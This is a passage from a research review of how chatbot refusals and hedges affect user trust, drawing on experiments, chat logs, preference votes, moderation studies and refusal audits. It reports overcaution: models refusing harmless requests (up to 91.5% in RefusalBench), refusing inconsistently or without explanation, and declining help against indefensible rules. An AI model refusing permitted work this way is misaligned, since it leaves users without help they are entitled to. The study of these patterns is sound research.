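| Impersonal hedges on half | 78% | 68% |
| First-person hedges on half | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and significantly improved the accuracy of their final answers. Impersonal hedges changed both measures in the same directions, but neither difference was significant. Accuracy rose with first-person hedges because agreement fell more for the AI's wrong answers than for its right ones. The AI was right exactly half the time, so an equal fall for both would have left accuracy unchanged.

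The experimenters assigned the hedges at random, so participants could not have used them to tell which answers were wrong. Checking is the more likely cause. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web on 34% of the questions with a hedge and 23% of those without.

The questionnaires only partly reflected this. Participants rated the system's trustworthiness almost the same after plain answers (3.90 out of 5) as after first-person hedges (3.86), but those who saw the hedges were less willing to depend on it. The finding that refusals had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a change in reliance.

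Hedging some answers did not make the others seem more certain. Confidence in the unhedged answers averaged 3.88 in the first-person group and 3.95 in the impersonal group, compared with 3.95 among people who never saw a hedge. This fits the result for refusals, where doubt about one question did not raise trust in the other answers. Seeing occasional hedges may have made people more careful in general. In the first-person group, people's final answers were right about 74% of the time even when the AI had not hedged, compared with 64% in the group that saw only plain answers. These figures come from separate analyses, however, and the researchers did not test the difference directly.

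A refusal leaves users no answer to check and may send them to another source for that question. It is unknown whether a refusal also prompts them to check the next answer.

### When a warning makes other claims more believable

The implied truth effect depends on readers not knowing whether a headline without a warning passed a fact check or was never checked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) show in *The Implied Truth Effect* that readers who give any weight to the possibility that it passed should believe the headline a little more.

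Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let p be the reader's initial probability that a headline is true and c the chance that fact-checkers have examined it. In the simplest case, where they never make mistakes, the probability after seeing no warning is:

P(true | no warning) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If half of all headlines are true (p = 0.5) and fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, a missing warning raises the probability that a headline is true to 0.67. If they examine a tenth, it rises only to 0.53. The same formula describes a chatbot that withholds a share c of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, which is the most favourable case for treating refusals as caution.

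In their first study, 5,271 people judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The perceived accuracy of headlines without the label rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This rise was statistically significant, but it would be less than 0.05 points on the five-point scale that Nahar and colleagues used. Nahar's experiment, with about 120 people in each group, was too small to detect it.

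In their second study, Pennycook and colleagues made the warning much more obvious by stamping "FALSE" in red across the picture on 12 of 16 false headlines. They also told the 1,568 participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. This time, participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. For false headlines without a stamp, the proportion they would consider sharing rose from 29.8% to 36.2%.

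A third group in this study also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines, so a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked. The effect slightly reversed, with people considering sharing 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines. Participants' explanations were consistent with this result, as 38% thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check when only false headlines had stamps, compared with 16% when true headlines had stamps too.

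This inference is partly rational. In the second study, 16 of the 20 headlines without a "FALSE" stamp were true, so a reader with no other information should have believed them more than the headlines shown to the group without stamps, half of which were true. The inference misled readers about the four false headlines that the fact-checkers had missed. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusals removed true and false answers equally, so the remaining answers were no more likely to be true.

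Chatbots may differ from labelled news for other reasons too. Readers can tell from a "FALSE" stamp that someone checked the claim and found it wrong, but "I'm unable to answer" gives no sign of a check. Readers can also see the headline under the stamp, and if it looks absurd, they learn that the fact-checkers have good judgement. Chatbot users can't judge a refusal this way because they don't see the answer the system would have given. A user who attributes refusals to privacy or safety rules also has no reason to think that the remaining answers passed an accuracy check.

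The effect would therefore be most likely in a chatbot that tells users it declines whenever it can't verify an answer. It might also appear if a company advertised such a policy. The stamps suggest marking the answers that the system has verified against a source, so that users don't assume it has verified everything. However, people became less willing to share even true headlines if they had no stamp, and users might likewise come to doubt good answers that are unmarked.

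### False alarms and uneven reliability

Parasuraman and Riley warned that false alarms lead people to neglect an automated system, and over-refusal is an obvious counterpart to false alarms. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), thirty-two students carried out a tracking task while an automated aid watched for faults in another system. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to missing faults. False alarms affected both how people responded to the aid's alarms and how far they depended on it when it was silent, while missed faults seemed to affect only the second.

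If refusals are like alarms and answers are like silence, needless refusals could also lower trust in the answers. Nahar and colleagues saw no such fall, even though they used ordinary questions that a chatbot could be expected to answer. But their participants received no information showing that a refusal was needless. An operator can often check a gauge to see that an alarm was false, whereas a chatbot's user has to already know the answer or get it elsewhere. Needless refusals therefore seem more likely to lower trust in answers among experts and among people who get a good reply to a refused question from a second chatbot.

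Inconsistency can also be useful because it keeps people watching for failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 24 people who were not pilots carry out a simulated flight task. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures than those with alternating reliability.

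The difference depended on workload. When people had only the monitoring to do, they caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or not. In the refusal experiment, if occasional refusals made people more watchful, they should have widened the gap in perceived accuracy between true and false answers. The gap was instead smaller with refusals (between 0.75 and 0.84 points) than without them (0.92), though the difference was not statistically significant. But Nahar and colleagues had told participants that the study was about judging accuracy and asked for a judgement after every answer, so participants may already have been attentive, like the people who had only the monitoring to do. Someone drafting a report with a chatbot's help has other things to think about, and is more likely to become complacent and to benefit from a reminder to be watchful.

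The flight task also differs from chatbot refusals in that the automation's accuracy changed, so watching it more closely was sensible. A chatbot that refuses a request on Monday and answers it on Tuesday may be equally accurate on both days. The user learns that its rules or filters are erratic, and might respond by rewording requests more often instead of checking answers more carefully.

Users should behave differently if refusals lower their trust in general than if refusals make them more watchful. Suppose a user accepts 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A general loss of trust might lower both figures by 15 points, to 75% and 45%, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Greater watchfulness would lower the second figure to 45% and leave the first near 90%, but the user would spend more time checking. First-person hedges produced something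 closer to the second pattern in people who could look things up. An experiment on refusals could look for both patterns while a second task kept participants busy.

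## Evidence from chat logs and preference data

Chat logs record how people respond when a chatbot refuses their own requests, whereas in the experiments described so far, researchers chose both the questions and the refusals. But comparing refused conversations with answered ones is misleading, because refusals are more common for risky requests, and people who send those are less likely to write again whatever the reply. In the log of the open model Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. Controlling for what they had asked reduced the gap to 3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

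### A natural experiment in inconsistent refusals

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a near-identical one in another. This inconsistency is a defect for users, but Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, treats it as a natural experiment in which users receive refusals roughly at random.

Kireyev analyzed conversations with 15 models from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research site where people could try many models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. A language model judged whether the first reply in each conversation was a refusal. Other software converted the user's opening request into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and a moderation tool scored its riskiness. Kireyev kept only requests with at least a slight risk score, because refusals occur among those requests.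 The outcome was whether the user sent another message in the same conversation.

Some requests have exact twins. Ten people or sessions asked one GPT-4 Turbo model, in identical words, for the synopsis of a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. Most requests have no such twin, so Kireyev also trained statistical models to predict two things from a request X: the chance of a refusal, e(X), and the chance that the user would write again after an answer, m(X). The estimated effect of a refusal is then:

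(1/R) × [ Σ over refused (Y − m(X)) − Σ over answered (e(X) / (1 − e(X))) × (Y − m(X)) ]

R is the number of refused conversations, and Y is 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not. The first sum compares what refused users did with what the model predicts they would have done after an answer. In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, that prediction was 29% and the user did not write again, so the conversation adds −0.29. The second sum corrects for errors in the predictions by comparing them with what users did after getting an answer, with most weight on requests like the refused ones.

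Four of the models appear in two pools of conversations, so there are 19 combinations of model and pool. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, shown in the table, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no statistically clear effect. The table's two middle columns are calculated from figures that Kireyev reports in a check on labelling errors.

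| Model and pool | Would have written again after an answer | Wrote again after a refusal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky requests | 34% | 17% | −17.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), risky requests | 28% | 14% | −13.4 |
| Vicuna-33b | 30% | 18% | −11.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), risky requests | 31% | 21% | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18% | 10% | −7.6 |
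| Vicuna-13b | 30% | 22% | −7.1 |
| GPT-4o, risky requests | 10% | 7% | −2.9 |

A refusal made users between 25% and 50% less likely to send another message. But at least two-thirds of these users would have stopped after one reply even if the model had answered.

In the one positive estimate, users of GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed 8 points more likely to write again after a refusal (95% interval −6 to +22). Kireyev traced the increase to persistent users who retried the same request. The estimate fell to 2 points when the analysis compared only conversations from different users. Users who kept writing after a refusal had usually not accepted it. Across the 13 combinations, 78% of their messages repeated the request or pressed harder for it, 10% moved to a new topic and 8% complained.

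One result in the logs hints that unexplained refusals may carry a larger penalty than explained ones. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the penalty was 16.6 points for shorter refusals and 9.6 for longer ones, and shorter refusals are more likely to lack a reason. However, the two margins of error overlap, and the requests that drew short refusals may have differed from the rest.

### Whether the coin toss is fair

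The method assumes that, apart from their requests' meaning and risk score, refused and answered users don't differ in any way that affects whether they continue. No test can prove this. For instance, a model might refuse because of a hostile tone that the 1,024 numbers capture poorly, and hostile users might also leave sooner.

Several checks make the direction of the effect more believable. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden difference between matched conversations would have to triple the odds of a refusal to account for the result. Adding the date to the analysis moved the estimates for the three largest WildChat pools by at most 0.13 points, even though the November 2023 model's refusal rate tripled between its release and March 2024. WildChat also ran its models at fixed randomness settings, whereas users of the LMSYS site could change those settings and nobody recorded their choices.

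The size of the effect is less certain. For most of the OpenAI models, the wording of a request predicted refusals very well, so chance played little part in whether many requests were refused, and the estimate relies on the statistical predictions. Comparing closely matched pairs directly changed the estimate from −17.4 to −30.6 points for the March 2023 model and from −9.8 to −3.8 points for the January 2024 model. When Kireyev relabelled the refusals with a second classifier, the effect was no longer significant for Vicuna-13b but remained significant for the other six models.

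A more awkward problem is that in many matched pairs, both conversations came from the same person. In the three largest WildChat pools, 77 to 84% of matched pairs shared an IP address. Someone who gets a refusal, opens a new chat and pastes in the same request appears in the data as one user who gave up and another who got an answer. Comparing only different users doesn't solve this, because the refused conversation still counts as abandoned even if the user started again a minute later.

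The logs are also old. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023 and the latest WildChat ones from July 2025. The change for the newest model, GPT-4.1 mini, was only −0.2 points, but this is weak evidence that refusals no longer drive people away. By the same calculation as in the table, only about 2% of its users would have written again after an answer, so the share could hardly have fallen. Refusals have also changed since these logs were collected. Newer models usually give a reason, which GPT-4o rarely did.

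### Leaving with accurate beliefs, staying with false ones

Even a perfect estimate of how many people leave would not measure trust calibration. Take a user who asks for the maximum dose of a medicine and gets a refusal because of a rule. Any of these reactions is possible:

| | Accurate belief about the refusal | False belief about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Realises that a rule forbids the answer and asks a pharmacist | Decides that the chatbot knows nothing about medicine |
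| Stays | Realises that a rule forbids the answer and asks for help with a letter | Decides that the chatbot answers only when certain, and believes whatever it says about side effects |

Chat logs don't show whether people who stopped writing understood the rule. In the November 2023 log, about 13 fewer people in 100 wrote again, and the effect would look the same whether all 13 had understood the rule or none had.

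Part of the fall may occur because a refusal leaves users little to discuss, not because of what they believe. After an answer, they can ask about something in it, such as a step they didn't follow. But a complete answer can also end the conversation, because the user has what they need.

Whether people still use a chatbot months later could also reflect their trust calibration, but Kireyev followed users only to their next message. The paper cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failed exchange. That figure doesn't establish that the failure caused customers to leave, or measure what they believed about the chatbot.

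### Votes against refusals

Preference data have a different weakness. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees replies from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single prompt.

To find the refusals, Pasch had 3,500 replies labelled by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then labelled the rest. It chose the right category for 88% of the replies held back for testing. "Ethical" refusals cite safety, law or propriety. "Technical" refusals cite a missing ability or missing information, so this category covers both inability and epistemic refusals. Disclaimers mention either kind of limit but still attempt an answer.

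| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch concludes that users find technical limits easier to accept than moral ones. However, differences between the requests may explain some of the gap. A model without live data can't give a good answer when someone asks for today's gold price, so a technical refusal is often compared with another weak response, while an ethical refusal may be compared with a response that completed the task.

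The labels are also least reliable for unexplained refusals. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is a bare "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in reply to a question about hacking a computer. The reply gives no ethical reason, so the coder has to guess it from the request, as a user would. The study has no separate win rate for refusals without a reason. The closest evidence is that the win rate for ethical refusals was about 9 points higher for each standard deviation of length. Length made no significant difference for technical refusals.

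Over-refusal probably accounts for some of the dislike. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the votes on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. The tool misses some harmful requests, so not all refusals of unflagged prompts were over-refusals.

As in any preference test, voters may also prefer a confident invention to an honest refusal. Pasch uses the votes as a proxy for satisfaction and acknowledges that they don't reveal people's reasons. The votes also don't show whether people thought the refusing model could have answered.

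### Repairing, restarting and giving up

Two studies from 2026 describe how people respond to problems in AI conversations in general, not only to refusals. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao, et al., 2026) examined 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic labeled the conversations with its own software and gave the researchers only aggregate results to protect users' privacy. The software found friction, meaning anything that slowed a user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations, and attributed 28.5% of these cases to limits on what the model could do.

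In about half of the conversations with friction (49.7%), users tried to repair the problem directly, for example by correcting Claude or by pasting in text that it couldn't reach through a link. In another 22.3%, they restated the request. They restarted in only 0.8%, but this figure covers only restarts within the same thread. Like Kireyev's data, it misses people who left and opened a new one. Repair led to a productive outcome in 61.8% of cases. Restating the request was less successful, and one common form of it made no progress in about a fifth of cases.

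These choices suggest what users believed. Someone who pastes in an article after Claude fails to open a link evidently concluded that it lacked access. Someone who rewords the request probably thinks that Claude misunderstood or was unwilling. Each response helps only if the user has identified the right cause, since pasting in the article does not help if a rule forbids summarising it. An unexplained refusal should therefore lead to more failed repair attempts than an explained one, but Shao and colleagues did not report refusals separately.

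Their data may also contain few policy refusals. Before sharing the results, Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, and these are probably where Claude refused most often. The labelling is another weakness. The researchers tested each label on ten conversations from WildChat, where the software's labels at first matched theirs 56% of the time, and revised the instructions until all ten matched. Because those ten were used for tuning, the perfect agreement is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on the other quarter of a million conversations. The software, rather than the users, also classified outcomes as productive or not.

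In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students used ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and submitted conversations with a note on what they had wanted, how it had gone and how satisfied they were. The researchers analysed 194 of these conversations. The average satisfaction rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet by the students' own accounts 23% of the conversations had failed in some way. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange. If the same holds for other users, a follow-up message counted as engagement will often come from someone who is struggling.

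One student stopped a long coding session because troubleshooting had become too much work. Another got frustrated and fell back on "simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". That choice could be good calibration if ChatGPT was unreliable on the harder work. It could also be undertrust that sustains itself, because someone who sends only easy tasks sees only successes and never finds out that the chatbot can do more. In a log, the second student would look like a satisfied regular user.

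Some problems also didn't show up in the ratings. One student rated a conversation 4 out of 5 despite sending 16 follow-ups and noting that about 10% of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate. The pilot provides little evidence about refusals, since Ojewale and colleagues attributed only one failure to a refusal or capability limit, when ChatGPT couldn't solve a problem within Google Docs. The students also chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rates may differ from those in their everyday use.

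### When a platform explains a removal

There is more evidence from social media on whether explanations change later behavior, because moderators explain some removals and not others. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds of future removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

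In a companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why their post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and more inclined to post again.

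Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may be more likely to explain removals to people who seem willing to learn, and those people might have broken fewer rules anyway. Fewer removals could also mean that users had learned to avoid detection.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied the form of removal messages using 11.8 million removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They estimated the probability that each user had withdrawn, kept breaking rules or complied, based on the user's later activity. Withdrawal was least likely after a message from a bot. The estimated probability of withdrawal was 0.085 higher when the message came from a shared moderator-team account and 0.072 higher when it came from an individual moderator. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as being too new to post, which are easy to take impersonally.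 But the difference also appeared for every other kind of violation, and was larger for serious ones.

Messages that gave causal reasons were followed by less rule-breaking, while long, elaborate ones were followed by more, especially when the content was harmful or illegal. This complicates the advice to explain more. Longer refusals did better in both the Arena votes and the GPT-4 Turbo log, however, so length alone is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. All of the messages that Zhou and colleagues studied contained some explanation, so they could not test whether explaining is better than giving no explanation. They also counted users as compliant if they neither withdrew nor broke more rules, whether or not they understood the reason.

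Chatbot refusals differ from Reddit post removals in two ways. A Reddit moderator usually knows which rule a post broke, whereas a chatbot's stated reason may be false. Refusals are also private. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that seeing an explanation addressed to someone else significantly affects how observers behave, but chatbot users can't learn from one another's refusals unless they share them.

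Still, the Reddit studies suggest a better outcome to measure in chat logs than whether people leave. Researchers could count later requests that the same rule would forbid and, separately, harmless requests on the same subject. A user who has understood that a company's assistant may not give tax advice should stop asking for it but still have the assistant add up expenses, whereas one who has concluded that the assistant is bad with money will stop doing both. WildChat's hashed IP addresses would let researchers follow many users from one conversation to the next. Where a model sometimes explains its refusal of a request and sometimes refuses the same request without explanation, chance would again provide the comparison group.

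## Audits of how consistently chatbots refuse

In an audit, researchers choose the requests and send the same ones to every system, whereas chat logs contain only the requests that people happened to send. Researchers can use an audit to measure how often each system refuses, and whether refusals depend on chance, wording, language or the model version.

Researchers choose a set of prompts in advance and send each one several times, because chatbots generate text partly at random. A person or another model then labels every reply as an answer, a refusal or something in between. The method comes from XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts.

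*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, grouped in sets of three that ask for the same work on different targets. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds to a human cell receptor, to part of the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin that the US government restricts. A model that judges risk well should help with the human receptor and be more cautious with the toxin. Each model received each prompt five times, with the same short instruction to act as a research assistant. In most cases, three other models labelled the replies by majority vote.

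The way an audit is run can produce misleading refusals. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta tested four models on 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that seemed to refuse one ambiguous prompt after another. A second analysis, which used a separate session for each prompt, showed that these refusals came from sending the prompts consecutively in a continuing session.

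### Where labelling goes wrong

Li and colleagues found that models sometimes announced a refusal and then did the task, or the reverse, so the researchers labelled only what each reply delivered. Anthropic describes a similar case in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports how the model performed in tests. The model declined to name a dose for an injection, then explained in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many replies of this kind as harmful, but the user might remember only the refusal.

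Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent harmful prompts to four small open models and had two larger models judge whether some of the replies were refusals, partial answers or full answers. The judges agreed on 89% of the replies they both labelled, and most often disagreed over whether a reply was a refusal or a partial answer. One judge also gave different labels to identical replies for 9 of the 154 prompts where a model had repeated itself word for word. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge refused to classify 0.5% of the replies.

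A yes-or-no label avoids some of these disputes but loses information. In RefusalBench, nine of the 18 leading models tended to give hedged, incomplete help with the riskiest prompts, which such a label can't record. The definition of a refusal can also change within one paper. Weidener and colleagues count direct refusals plus empty or off-topic replies in their methods section, but direct refusals plus evasive replies in their results section. The totals happen to be close, at 30.4% and 30.2% of all replies.

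Visible fallbacks are hard to count. When safeguards blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded such fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks and included the substitute's answers in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. This doesn't contradict the 8%, because Anthropic measured users' sessions rather than test tasks.

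### The same request, answered and refused

Larsen sent each of 876 harmful prompts to each model 20 times, at four levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received at least one reply labelled differently from the others. By a looser standard, 7% to 12% of prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. Some of the variation came from labelling partial answers separately from refusals. Counting them as refusals cut the average share of inconsistent prompts from 25% to 11%.

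Responses varied most for requests near an unclear boundary. In the model that Larsen examined most closely, 89% of prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of those about self-harm. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. All the prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so the study doesn't show how consistently models refuse harmless ones.

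*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests that chance differences in a model's written reasoning partly determine whether it refuses. The researchers generated several pieces of reasoning for each prompt, then several answers from each piece. In all four models, refusals varied substantially less among answers based on the same reasoning.

Some commercial systems are far more predictable. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different results in only 6 of 703 matched runs of RefusalBench, which would be very unlikely if either version often refused by chance. The judges attributed 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this is consistent with a filter that returns a few fixed messages.

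When refusals vary by chance, users of the same chatbot can form opposite beliefs about it. Suppose a chatbot refuses a particular harmless request in 30% of runs, independently each time. Of the people who try three times, 34% see no refusals (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), 63% see a mixture and 3% see only refusals. Someone who got three answers will reasonably believe that the chatbot does this task, while someone who tried once and got a refusal will reasonably believe that it can't or won't.

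Auditors, like users, can be misled by a small number of runs. If a chatbot refuses a prompt 10% of the time, five runs will contain no refusals 59% of the time. An average over many prompts can also hide whether refusals are random. A 30% refusal rate could mean that the chatbot refuses each prompt in 30% of runs, or that it always refuses 30% of prompts and always answers the rest. Retrying a prompt helps users only in the first case, so an audit should report the results for each prompt as well as the average.

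### Wording, identity and language

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examines false refusals by older open models on tasks such as judging whether a text is offensive. Several models refused more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. With the least insistent wording, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 40%. Wording made almost no difference when the task was to judge the logical relation between two sentences, so its effect seems to depend on how sensitive the subject is. False refusals also varied with the persona described in the prompt. If current chatbots respond in the same way to what users say about themselves, two people could get different replies to the same question without knowing it.

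An operator's standing instructions can affect refusals even more. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 of their prompts under four alternative instructions. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 27 to 87 points. A user who uses the same model in two companies' products could therefore find it strict in one and permissive in the other.

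An election audit by Stanusch and colleagues, published in September 2025, shows that whether a chatbot refuses can depend heavily on the language of the question. The researchers wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask, half about the 2024 European Parliament election and half about that year's US presidential election. They translated the questions into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Software then sent every version to Microsoft's Copilot twice, for 2,000 queries in total, and the researchers counted how often Copilot blocked the answer.

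Copilot blocked 93% of the English questions about the European election but only 23% of the Greek ones. For the American election, it blocked 96% of the English questions and 20% of the German ones. In a smaller test in five languages, swapping American election terms for European ones lowered the share of blocked prompts from 91% to 72%.

Stanusch and colleagues manually tested Gemini and ChatGPT with 20 election prompts in five languages. Gemini answered only 2% of the time, while ChatGPT rarely blocked a prompt. ChatGPT sometimes gave an epistemic refusal, replying that it had no information about an election result. It also made errors, such as stating that no EU member state has compulsory voting. The rates for the three chatbots aren't strictly comparable, because Copilot received different prompts through an automated system. But the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT is too large for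 small differences in method to explain.

Three months later, the researchers sent 50 of the European questions to Copilot again in four languages. The share it blocked had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, a change the researchers found only by chance. Copilot now treated the languages more alike, but anyone who had learned that it didn't discuss elections held an outdated belief.

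### What European law requires

Neither of the EU's two main laws in this area clearly requires a chatbot to explain a refusal. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Stanusch and colleagues point out that it defines content moderation in terms of information that users provide, so the definition does not easily cover text that a chatbot writes. Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict something a user has posted, but a refusal withholds something the user has asked for.

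The DSA's rules on risk are more relevant. They require search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. The European Commission designated Bing as one of these search engines in April 2023, and Stanusch and colleagues conclude that the rules cover Copilot because it is built into Bing. They found Gemini's position less clear because it has its own web address, although the Commission asked Google in March 2024 how it was handling election risks from generative AI.

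The EU's AI Act covers chatbots but, as Stanusch and colleagues note, does not address content moderation. It presumes that a model inside a designated search engine meets the Act's risk-management duties if it meets those in the Digital Services Act, unless significant new risks emerge. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to start fining providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Those fines enforce duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk, not explanations to users.

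A duty to reduce risk could encourage unexplained refusals, because blocking every election question is a simple way to avoid wrong answers. Stanusch and colleagues prefer strict, consistent blocking to ChatGPT's approach. Such blocking would limit misinformation, but it would not show voters whether the chatbot lacked the facts or was barred from giving them.

### Model versions and current over-refusal rates

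Refusal rates in RefusalBench ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the 19 models. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Riskiest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

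Grok 4.20 distinguished best between harmless and risky prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, so a refusal from it is little evidence that a request is risky. Refusals can also change abruptly with a new version. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered in most runs, and 21 of them were harmless. No prompts changed in the other direction. A biologist who had learned which prompts Opus 4.6 would refuse would have had to learn again after the upgrade.

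Developers' own figures for over-refusal are much lower. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of its harmless test prompts through the programming interface and 0.34% on claude.ai, where the company adds its own instructions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 0.59% and 1.54%. The prompts cover sensitive subjects in seven languages, but Anthropic pools the results, which would hide differences between languages like those in Copilot. Anthropic also ran the tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

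The contrast is sharpest for Claude Opus 4.5, which appears in both kinds of test. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.23%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, while Weidener and colleagues found that the model refused 32.9% of harmless protein prompts. Some of this 140-fold gap must come from the questions, since protein design is close to what biological safeguards are meant to block. Filters may account for more of it, because RefusalBench tested the service that customers use, including any filters around the model.

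### Refusing to help break unjust rules

Over-refusal tests use harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) instead studies requests for help breaking rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates by family status. It uses the term "blind refusal" for declining such requests without regard to whether the rule is defensible.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 messages in the voice of people who wanted to get around a rule. In most cases the rule was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by someone without the authority to do so, or the person had a good reason for an exception. In the control cases the rule was fair. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the bad rule.

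Across 18 configurations of models from seven families, 75.4% of replies about indefensible rules gave no usable help. That figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels without doing what the user asked. Models helped in 24.6% of these cases and 4.2% of the control cases, so the fairness of a rule had some effect on their replies. Dangerous content explains only some of the refusals, because models still declined 59.6% of the requests that needed no dangerous knowledge. Grok 4 helped most often, in 58% of cases, but it also helped people evade a third of the fair rules.

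In 57.5% of cases with indefensible rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they often still refused to help. This figure is probably too high, because GPT-5.4 labelled the replies and human reviewers thought it found this kind of discussion too often. The reviewers agreed closely with its labels for whether a model had helped.

"Blind" also describes only some of the 75.4% of replies that were unhelpful. GPT-5.4 classified about 70% of these as citing a separate harm, such as physical danger or legal exposure. The other 30%, or about 23% of all replies about indefensible rules, relied on the rule alone. The true share may be larger, because the reviewers thought GPT-5.4 was also too quick to identify such harms.

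Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help evading a landlord's rule. If the chatbot says the rule looks discriminatory but refuses to help, the tenant at least learns that it understands the problem. If it says only "I can't help with that," the tenant might conclude that the rule is valid, or that the chatbot knows nothing about housing. Pattison and colleagues didn't study users, so whether people draw these conclusions is unknown.

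### From refusal rates to beliefs

Audits measure how chatbots behave but not what users believe about them. To connect the two, researchers first need to know which requests people send. Someone who sends Claude Opus 4.5 ten harmless requests like those in Anthropic's test has about a 2% chance of seeing at least one refusal, compared with about 98% for ten requests like the harmless ones in RefusalBench. Neither user sees a representative sample of the model's behavior, and researchers can't tell from an audit how many users resemble each.

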